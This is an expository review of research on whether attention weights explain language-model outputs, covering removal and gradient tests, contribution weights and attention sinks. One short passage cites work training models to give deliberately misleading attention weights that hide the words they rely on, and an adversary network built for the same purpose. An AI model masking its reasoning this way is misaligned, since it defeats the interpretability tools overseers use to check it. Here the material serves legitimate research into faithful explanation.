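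A probe is also a weaker test of availability than a partial report. Sperling's observers had to produce the letters themselves, so the information must have been in a form they could use. A probe is a separately trained classifier, and it may find information that the model's own layers never use. Acharya and colleagues do not claim that the models used what the probes found, and a word's last letter has no obvious use in processing a sentence that contains no question. To show that a model uses information, researchers need a removal test, such as deleting randomly chosen passages from the context.

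## The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights are available after one run of the model, whereas a removal test requires another run for each word removed. Many researchers had therefore got used to colouring each word of a text by its weight and treating the picture as an explanation of the output. In 2019, three groups tested whether the weights could be trusted as explanations.

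Most of their networks were recurrent, and none were large transformers. A recurrent network is an older design that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The usual version reads the text in both directions, so its vector for each word, called a hidden state, can contain information from anywhere in the text. In the simplest design, a single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a classifier turns the sum into an answer. Each word has only one weight, so there are no heads or layers to choose between, and the hidden state serves as the value vector. The numbers from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but people still use the arguments.

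### Do the weights agree with removal tests?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) started from the premise that if attention weights show which words are responsible for an output, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance do. Replacing them with weights that favour quite different words should also change the output.

To check the first expectation, they trained networks on ten datasets. The tasks included judging film reviews, identifying diabetes from patients' hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about CNN news articles. For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by a removal test that left out one word at a time, and by gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input.

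They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives about 0. A τ of 0.3 means that the rankings agree on 65 per cent of the pairs. Where a table cell has two figures, each is the average for one of the two possible answers.

| Task | Weights and removal | Weights and gradients | Weights and gradients, words encoded separately |
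|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital summaries | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

For the last column, Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that encodes each word separately. Agreement rose sharply, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement arose because the recurrent encoder mixes information between words before the attention layer weighs them.

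Noise could also explain the low correlations. A film review in this dataset has 179 words on average, most of them irrelevant, and the order in which two measures rank irrelevant words is arbitrary. But the same noise should have lowered the correlation between removal and gradients, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between the weights and removal. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that they had not ruled out that the weights might be right about the few most important words and wrong only further down the list. This matters because most people look only at the top few words in a heat map.

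### Different weights, same output

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states unchanged and shuffled the weights among them, 100 times for each text. In many texts the typical change in the output was tiny, even when one word had started with most of the weight. For a review that called a film "a waste of time", the network put most of its weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, which meant the review was almost certainly negative. Shuffling the weights typically moved that score by 0.006.

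They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, they found a set that favoured the word "was" and still gave an output of 0.01. They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. Many texts had alternatives whose distance from the original weights was close to 0.69. The diabetes task was an exception when the network had identified a patient as diabetic. In those cases, shuffling changed the output a lot and distant alternatives were hard to find, probably because a few words in the summary clearly indicated the diagnosis.

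Shuffling attention weights can leave the output unchanged. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector v, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9v + 0.1v = v. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 also give v, as does any other pair that sums to 1.

Different attention weights can produce the same output even when the vectors differ. A classifier with two possible answers reduces each hidden state to one number, which measures how strongly it supports one of the answers, and takes the weighted average of these numbers. If the numbers for three words are 2, 0 and 1, splitting the weight equally between the first two gives an average of 1, and so does putting all of it on the third. With 179 words, a great many sets of weights give the same average. Fewer sets of weights give the same output in tasks with more possible answers, and shuffling the weights did have larger effects on the CNN questions.

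The experiment shows that the output did not depend on that particular distribution of weights. It does not show that the network did not use "waste". A recurrent encoder may have copied the negative sentiment from "waste" into the hidden states of the words around it, including "was". The output would then depend on "waste" whichever of the two states got the weight, so someone who sees only the heat map and the score can't tell which word was responsible.

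### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else it does, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten them by hand, separately for each text, with alternatives that no trained network had produced.

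They proposed four tests, using the datasets with two possible answers. First, they checked whether the tasks needed attention by training the same recurrent network with equal weights on every word. This made almost no difference on the two news datasets. F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.942 to 0.934 for hockey and baseball and from 0.964 to 0.960 for the other. They reasonably dropped both datasets, because we can't learn much about what attention weights explain from a network that doesn't need them. This gives a reason to set aside the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results, those for hockey and baseball, but not the figures for film reviews or diabetes.

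Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without anyone trying to change them. On short sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), the networks had similar weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's success in finding very different weights for those patients less impressive.

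For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation, and had it combine the words using the recurrent network's weights, which were fixed in advance. If those weights are arbitrary, they should not help the classifier.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
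| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple classifier, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple classifier, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple classifier, recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple classifier, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The borrowed weights helped on all four tasks and worked better than the ones the simple classifier learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task.

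The last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second recurrent network, the adversary, to give nearly the same outputs as the first while using weights as different as possible. Training minimised

difference in outputs − λ × difference in weights

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Because one set of parameters had to work for every text, this was much harder than adjusting each text by hand. The results depended on the task. On IMDb, the adversary reached an average distance of 0.615, not far from the maximum, and still scored 0.905. On the diabetes task, a distance of 0.409 cost nothing, but at 0.646 the score had fallen to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate, but they confirmed that a whole network can be trained to give misleadingly different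 weights on some tasks.

They also found it reassuring that the adversary's weights were a poor guide for the simple classifier. With the adversary's IMDb weights, the classifier scored only 0.700, well below its score with equal weights. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the simple classifier needs weights on words that are informative by themselves. The adversary may have moved information from "waste" to the position of "was" and then put its weight there. Its weights would then correctly record where its attention layer found the information, but they would be useless to a classifier that sees only "was". The test shows whether weights point to useful words, not whether a given network used them.

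### Plausible or faithful, one explanation or the only one

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace required it to be faithful to the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers ask only for a plausible explanation, a rationale that makes sense to a reader, much as people justify their past actions with a story that need not describe what happened in their brains. They argued that the experiments do not undermine that research, because only human judges can assess whether a rationale is plausible.

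That is true, but a plausible explanation doesn't necessarily show which words a network used. A heat map with "waste" in dark red is plausible because a human reader would also have picked "waste", but it would look just as plausible if the network had based its verdict on the length of the review. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that readable, persuasive explanations of this sort can give people unjustified confidence in a model. Sun treats usefulness as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness, because an explanation can help people do a task better whether or not it is faithful.

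Jain and Wallace also disagreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter about whether an explanation has to be the only one. In a review that calls a film both dull and tedious, weight on either word may lead to the same verdict. Jain and Wallace counted the existence of a second, equally good set of weights against the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that people offer attention as an explanation, not *the* explanation, and that the network actually computed one particular set of weights.

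Both sides have a point. If the network put its weight on "dull", the fact that "tedious" would have served as well does not make "dull" the wrong answer. But if the weights could have been quite different without changing the output, they are not enough to show that the output depended on that word. That takes separate evidence, which the removal tests supplied. The dispute began over Jain and Wallace's finding that different weights could produce the same output, but the weak correlations they reported, which nobody contested, bear more directly on which inputs a network uses.

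Someone who wants to hide what a network relies on can also train it to produce misleading attention weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues trained models to assign low attention weights to words they still used.

### Removing the item with the highest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) examined the top of the attention ranking, which Jain and Wallace had left open. They used networks that sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's star rating, with five or ten possible answers. Their main design has two attention layers, one that weighs the words within each sentence and one that weighs the sentences, and they tested only the second. The documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences.

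Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 again, and checked whether the decision changed. It changed in only about 9 to 14 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen sentence. In only about 1 to 3 per cent of documents did the random sentence change the decision when the top one did not. The sentence with the highest weight therefore tends to be more influential than the average sentence, but it is usually not decisive. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is because several sentences often carry the same message. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in three sentences, any one of which is enough for the decision.

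Removing a single input may not change the decision if other inputs carry the same information, so "Is Attention Interpretable?" also reports a test that removes sentences or words from the top of the ranking until the decision changes. A good ranking should need few removals. The test compared the ranking by weight with a ranking by gradients, meaning how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the weight ranking did. In networks that weighed individual words rather than sentences, both rankings often had to remove a large share of a text of a hundred words or more, which is too long a list to serve as an explanation.

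Gradients lost this advantage when only the top-ranked item was removed. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the word or sentence with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the one ranked first by gradient. So the weights identify the single most important item reasonably well, but are worse at identifying the full set of items behind a decision.

Serrano and Smith also varied how far the encoder could spread information. Decisions changed much sooner when each hidden state drew only on a word's close neighbours than when it drew on the whole text. With no encoder, the weights were about as good as the gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding for words encoded separately, although the two groups used different tests. Attention weights seem to describe fairly well what an attention layer takes from the vectors it receives, but reading them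 as weights on the original words can be misleading.

A word whose own position gets no attention weight may still affect the answer, because the encoder may already have used it to change the hidden states at all the other positions. In Broadbent's model, a word that is filtered out can't have this kind of indirect effect, because the filter comes before the analysis of meaning.

### The case for attribution methods

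Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were debating whether attention explains predictions. The goal in these papers was to find which input words mattered for a prediction, usually for a developer who needed a faithful answer. Attribution methods, which assign each input a share of responsibility for an output, exist for that purpose. They follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in it. Researchers had even been evaluating attention by its agreement with gradients, which they could have used directly.

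Convenience is also a weak reason for using attention weights as explanations. Gradient methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a programmer can request them in a line of code. Removing each of n words in turn takes n + 1 runs, which is slower but still possible for short texts.

Bastings and Filippova distinguish an output's sensitivity to an input from the input's contribution to the output. If the output is 10p + q, where p is 0 and q is 3, it is more sensitive to p, because a small change in p would move it ten times as far as the same change in q. But all of its value comes from q. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying the gradient by the input gives the contribution, which is 0 for p and 3 for q.

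Plain gradients also fail when an output has levelled off. Let d and t be 1 if a review contains "dull" and "tedious" and 0 if not, and let the network's score for "negative" be the smaller of 1 and d + t. With both words present, removing either one changes nothing, and both gradients are zero as well. A method called integrated gradients gets round this by starting from a baseline x′, such as an empty text, and moving in small steps to the real input x:

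contribution of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average gradient for input i along the way

In the example, the score rises during the first half of the journey and stays flat during the second, so the average gradient for each word is 0.5, and "dull" and "tedious" get 0.5 each. This divides the credit more sensibly than removing one word at a time, which gives both words zero.

Bastings and Filippova do not recommend any one of these methods, and they admit that the methods have faults. Removal can leave odd texts, and some methods give unreliable or unintuitive results. A separate score for each word also shows little about how the words worked together.

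They also doubted that text classification was the right task for testing attention. Shuffled or equal weights hardly hurt a classifier, but a translation network gets much worse if its weights are all equal. Translation is also where Bahdanau and colleagues had first read the weights as a sign of importance. Ding and colleagues found in 2019, however, that attribution methods matched words with their translations better than attention weights did.

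Other researchers tried to repair attention instead. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts, including sparser weights and extra guidance during training. One of them supports the view that mixing caused the problem. According to Bastings and Filippova, Mohankumar and colleagues noticed that a recurrent network's hidden states are often very similar, and trained networks to keep them distinct. Removing highly weighted states then changed decisions more easily, as expected if similar states had been substituting for each other.

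### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

The ideal test would use texts where the experimenter already knows which word the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) came close in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave models a passage that contradicts what the models had learned in training, for example that the football club Newport County is headquartered in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have got the word from the passage, so a good explanation should rank "Ankara" near the top.

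The test covered five language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the answer word, so a method that always ranked it second would score 0.5. When the prompt contained two competing passages, attention weights scored 0.162, about the same as always ranking the answer sixth. Integrated gradients scored 0.436. But the best score, 0.526, also came from attention weights.

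The difference was in the choice of head. The first set of weights came from the most influential head in the model's last layer, and the second from the head in any layer that did most to raise the chosen answer above its rival. Attention weights can evidently be a good guide to where an answer came from if one already knows which head to look at. Finding that head required analyzing what each head added to the output, and the weights do not contain that information.

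Sun and colleagues also tested whether the scores reveal if an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, masking one word at a time typically removed about 20 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer's source, and the weights of the well-chosen head removed 16.5 per cent. Integrated gradients and the last-layer weights removed only about 9 per cent. All the methods did worse on longer passages. Bastings and Filippova's advice to prefer attribution methods therefore holds only in part, since a method can be good at finding the answer word but poor at showing whether the model used the passage.

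Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They gave models yes-or-no questions about a passage, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded how each removal shifted the balance between "yes" and "no". Different models had very similar attention patterns, but the average attention in one model typically explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in another model's removal effects.

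The 0.5 per cent figure exaggerates the failure. It comes from comparing one model's attention with a different model's behaviour, and the removal effects in one open model explained only about 40 per cent of those in another, so the realistic maximum is closer to 40 per cent than 100. Removal effects can also be positive or negative, because a sentence can push towards "yes" or "no", but attention weights are never negative. Attention could therefore track how strongly sentences matter and still do badly on this measure, although 0.5 per cent is still far below 40.

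The same experiments confirm that results depend heavily on how one combines the weights of many heads and layers. Averaging the weights gave results almost unrelated to those from tracing them through the layers, with one set explaining at most 5.4 per cent of the variation in the other.

Weights can also stay nearly the same while the output changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a test in which a model is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. Just before the model answered, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model went on to use it and 1.2 per cent when it did not. "Do not" received 0.6 per cent in both cases. These figures are averages over many heads and could hide a difference in a few of them, but no one could tell from the averages alone which answers would contain the forbidden word.

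Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the weights directly, much as the shuffling test did. They first found that replacing small words such as prepositions could harm a model's predictions, especially in OPT-1.3B. If these words work by attracting attention, giving them more attention should improve predictions. To test this, they raised the words' scores before the softmax, which increased the attention on them by 16 to 24 per cent. Two models did not improve, a third seemed to get worse, and in OPT the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

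They conclude that the words matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of how much attention they receive. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Training had already adjusted the weights to suit the rest of the model, so shifting them all in one direction might not help even if the original weights were essential. They also tested the two Llama models with only two random samples each.

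Removal tests, still the most common way to compare methods, also need care. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out a flaw in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can rank higher for that reason alone. Cunningham and Muça Cirone avoided this by removing the same share of tokens under every method, so the flaw can't explain why raw attention weights came last in their tests on four language models. The results improved when they accounted for the value vectors.

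## Tokens with high weight and little effect

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token with a large weight can still add little to the head's output if its value vector is short. This helps explain why raw weights ranked last in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests.

### The length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) took the length of the vectors into account in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A head multiplies its weighted sum by one more learned matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Multiplying the whole sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each value vector by it first, so the head's output is still a plain sum:

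output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each token adds by the length of αⱼvⱼ instead of by αⱼ alone. Here αⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and vⱼ is the token's value vector after the extra matrix is applied.

They applied this measure to BERT, an early encoder model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph. In 2019, Clark and colleagues had found that many heads put very large weights on the separators, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head puts its weight on a separator when no other token is relevant.

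Separators with larger attention weights tended to have shorter value vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The two roughly cancelled, so the separators added little despite their large weights.

For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were almost unrelated (correlation −0.06), so the lengths can't be inferred from the weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). A heat map of BERT's weights would therefore not show how little the most common words contribute.

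Vector lengths also helped in matching words with their translations, a task on which attention weights had done worse than attribution methods in 2019. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times and compared its word matches with those made by people. In the best layer, the average error was 29.8 per cent with raw weights and 25.0 per cent with weighted lengths. Weighted lengths had a lower error than the gradient method Ding and colleagues had used, and fell between two standard word-matching programs, which had errors of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. Across all layers, the average error was 68.5 per cent with weights and 60.4 per cent with lengths, so the choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of measure.

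### Adding direction

Two tokens can have equally long weighted vectors and still have opposite effects, one adding to the output and the other reducing it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore measure how much of the output's length comes from each token. They take the dot product of the token's weighted vector with the output o and divide it by the squared length of the output:

cⱼ = (o · αⱼvⱼ) / ‖o‖²

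They call cⱼ the token's contribution weight. The weighted vectors add up to o, so the numerators add up to o · o, which is ‖o‖², and the contribution weights of all tokens sum to 1. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so the formula splits into three factors:

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(vⱼ, o)

A token's contribution weight depends on its attention weight, the size of its value vector relative to the output, and the alignment of that vector with the output, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, so a contribution weight can be negative.

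Take three tokens whose value vectors have only one entry each, so that direction is just a plus or minus sign:

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −19% |
| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 71% |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 48% |

The output is 0.42. Token A has four-fifths of the attention but slightly reduces the output. Its three factors are 0.80, 0.1/0.42 (about 0.24) and −1. Token C has a sixteenth of A's weight but contributes nearly half of the output. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure would rank the tokens correctly here, but it would assign A 14 per cent of the total length and would not show that A's contribution is opposite in direction to those of B and C.

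For a real layer with many heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare each weighted vector with the combined output of all the heads. A token can then get a low score because the head adds little to the layer's output, even if the token dominates that head's output.

A token with a contribution of zero can still change the output. Suppose two weighted vectors are (1, 1) and (0, −1). Their sum is (1, 0), which is at right angles to the second vector, so the first token gets 100 per cent of the credit and the second gets none. Without the second token, however, the output would be (1, 1), which is 41 per cent longer and points 45 degrees away. The measure gives the second token no credit for cancelling part of the first token's vector.

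### How well contribution weights predict removal effects

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four measures on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B), using school mathematics problems and educational web pages. The measures were the raw weight, the weight times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight.

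For each head, they scored every token by the measure's average over all later positions. They then removed the same share of tokens from the top or the bottom of the ranking by setting their value vectors to zero. They did this layer by layer, so each change carried through to the later layers.

They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a method ranks tokens well, removing the top-ranked ones should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should raise it very little.

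On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in both tests, in all four models and at every removal rate. Raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying by the length of the value vector helped, and including its direction helped most. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on the web pages. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone used contribution weights to choose which tokens to drop, Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates on several question-answering and reasoning tests. The advantage was smaller, and some results were erratic, when they ranked tokens across all layers together.

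Setting a token's value vector to zero removes less than deleting the word from the text, because the word still enters the model and its information can still pass up the residual stream at its own position. It does remove exactly what the contribution weight measures, so the test favors that measure over the raw weights. But perplexity depends on the whole model, and later layers can cancel or fail to use what an earlier layer added, so a token with a large share of one layer's output may still have little effect on the prediction.

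The main tests also left out a small group of tokens whose vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction as that of the marker that opens the text. In a further test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed these tokens to be removed too. Raw weights ranked them at the top, and the models collapsed as soon as they were removed. By the ordinary standard of a removal test, this would count as a success for raw weights, since they had identified the tokens the models needed most. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat it as a fault because these tokens carry almost no meaning. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which words mattered, but it means that the better result for contribution weights applies only to the other tokens.

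### How much of the contribution the weights explain

For Llama-3.1-8B, they also calculated how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor accounts for. The figures below are for the web pages, and those for the mathematics problems were very similar.

| Share of variation explained by | All tokens | First token only | All except the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
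| Alignment | 3.6% | 51.8% | 2.8% |
| Weight × relative size | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Weight × alignment | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative size × alignment | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

Across all tokens, the attention weight explains almost none of the variation in the contribution weight. Without the first token it explains 45 per cent, and multiplying it by alignment raises this to 83 per cent. The contribution weight is by definition the product of all three factors, so these percentages describe how the formula behaves in one model and are not evidence about what the model's answers depend on. They do show that raw weights fail mostly because of the first token, and that they are a rough guide to the contribution of the other tokens.

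On average, the first token received 71 per cent of the attention in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and accounted for 14 per cent of the contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the shares were 63 and 24 per cent. The published figures for the 3-billion-parameter model are identical to those for the 8-billion-parameter model to three decimal places, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.

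### How researchers noticed attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of attention but carries little content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), having come across it while trying to keep chatbots running through very long conversations. Other researchers had seen similar patterns in 2019.

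In a conversation that lasts for days, the stored keys and values would fill the memory. To save memory, Xiao and colleagues tested keeping only the most recent ones, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose to 5,158, so the model could no longer predict the text. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

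Those four tokens came from the opening of the book and could hardly have mattered for a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. To check this, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, and perplexity was 5.60. The model needed tokens in those positions, but which tokens they were made little difference.

Dropping the earliest tokens harmed some models much more than others. Perplexity rose from about 10 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B and from about 12 to 22 in Pythia-12B.

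Attention maps showed why the collapse happened. In Llama-2-7B, heads in every layer above the lowest two put much of their attention on the first token. Suppose a head gives that token a weight of 0.90 and four other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Without the first token, softmax divides by a much smaller total, and the other four weights become ten times as large. A head that had been adding almost nothing now adds a great deal, and this happens in many heads at once.

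A removal test would rank the first token as extremely important. That is correct in one sense, because the output depends on having a token in that position, but it does not depend on which word the token is. The weight on an attention sink like this one reflects the position's role in the head's arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to whether the model uses the word.

Sinks are also common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used language models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. Punctuation marks, words with little meaning and, in models that process images, patches of plain background can also be sinks.

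### Why weights that sum to 1 encourage sinks

Many attention heads are useful only on some inputs. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes one in the first layer of Gemma 7B. This head puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the marker that opens the text. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector of any token and the marker has the shortest, so the head's output is substantial after an apostrophe and close to zero elsewhere.

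Softmax makes such a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the head cannot switch off. Spreading the weight evenly would add an average of irrelevant words. Putting nearly all of it on a token with a very short value vector comes much closer to adding nothing. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first token usually serves this purpose because every later position can attend to it, whereas later tokens are visible to fewer positions.

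*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows how the first token attracts so much weight. Its key vector is shorter than those of other tokens, which by itself would lower its attention scores. But this vector points in nearly the same direction as later tokens' queries, which raises the scores by more than the short length lowers them.

The best evidence that normalisation is the cause comes from *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026). The paper proves that a single-layer softmax model can learn to respond only at a position marked by a trigger, and do it well, only if every other position attends strongly to a sink. In an experiment, a trained model put almost all its weight on the first position whenever there was no trigger. A second model replaced softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights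 to sum to 1. It did the task about equally well with almost no weight on the first position. This comparison isolates the effect of normalisation. The proof does not cover every sink in language models, because they do many things besides responding to triggers.

### A brake on mixing

If sinks appear in nearly every language model, they may do something useful beyond taking up spare weight. Barbero and colleagues argue that they keep the vectors of different tokens distinct. Attention mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar for the model to distinguish the tokens. A head that puts its weight on a sink mixes very little, so sinks slow this process.

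Barbero and colleagues replaced a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" with "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. When they left out the marker that opens the text, the change spread much further and the heads' attention was more evenly distributed.

If Barbero and colleagues are right, sinks should be stronger in larger models, which have more layers of mixing, and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model put at least 80 per cent of their attention on the first token, compared with 73 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128 tokens at a time but common in those trained on much longer texts.

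These trends fit the theory, but they could have other explanations. A larger model has more heads and may have more specialised ones, like the apostrophe head, that are inactive most of the time. A longer text contains more irrelevant words, so a head benefits more from putting unneeded weight on a token that has little effect.

The experiment on Gemma has a different weakness. The change may have spread more widely without the marker partly because the model had stopped working. Barbero and colleagues found that their own small models broke down without the marker if it had always been the first token in training, with perplexity rising from about 15 to about 1,900. Models trained without a marker also formed sinks, on whichever token came first.

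### Can a sink suppress other tokens?

In both accounts, the sink is useful because it adds almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that it also counteracts the other tokens' contributions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly the same way (average cosine about 0.2), while the first token's vector points slightly against them (cosine about −0.2).

Every unmasked token gets at least a tiny weight, so hundreds of irrelevant words could together push the output in the direction their value vectors share. The sink's value vector is short, but the head multiplies it by a very large weight, and the result offsets part of this push.

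Token A in the earlier example is a sink of this kind. It reduces the output from 0.50 to 0.42. If its weight rose to about 0.96, with B and C sharing the rest in the same proportion as before, the three contributions would cancel to zero. With a weight of 1, the output would be −0.1. The head's output is therefore closest to zero when the sink has most of the attention but not all of it.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this pattern in Llama, where outputs were shortest at sink weights clearly below 1. The minimum would also fall somewhat below 1 if the sink's vector were at right angles to the others, so the negative cosines are more direct evidence that it points against them.

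They then shrank the first token's value vector to zero in steps, in the layers that have sinks, and tested the model on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. If the sink were only a place to put unused weight, shortening an already short vector should have made almost no difference.

This test complements the one by Xiao and colleagues, who dropped the first tokens and so increased all the other weights. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left the token in place, so in the first layer they altered, every weight stayed the same and only the sink's vector was missing. The vector evidently has some effect, so the sink does more than take up weight.

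It is less certain that the vector helps by opposing the others. A sink's weighted vector is similar from one text to the next, so the rest of the model could have come to rely on it as a constant. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that fits this view. Each head in a version of GPT-2 had an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token, and most of the attention went to them. Removing a constant that later layers depend on would raise perplexity whichever way it pointed. Replacing the sink's vector with one of the same length but a different direction could separate the two explanations.

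These accounts are compatible. Attention weights must sum to 1, so unused weight has to go somewhere. Placing it on a token with a short vector slows the mixing of information between tokens, and the vector's direction may reduce the remaining contribution of irrelevant words. The evidence is strongest for the link to the sum-to-1 constraint and weakest for active suppression.

Neither Broadbent's filter model nor Treisman's theory has a counterpart to a selected input that cancels others. In Broadbent's model, a selected message can crowd out others by using up the channel's capacity, but it can't subtract from a message that has also got through. A sink is also the reverse of the "Barack" example, because heads give it high weight although the word itself is of almost no use.

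### Models designed to need fewer sinks

If sinks arise because the weights must sum to 1, a designer can relax that rule. One way is to add 1 to the total that softmax divides by:

weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

where sⱼ is the score of token j. If three tokens each have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, the same as if all three scores were high. With the added 1, each gets about 0.04, and the head adds very little.

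Xiao and colleagues tried this in a small model of 160 million parameters, but the model still needed a few initial tokens to work well on long texts. Another model, trained with the same learnable placeholder token at the start of every text, needed only that token. But the placeholder is itself a sink, so this design only moves the sink away from real words.

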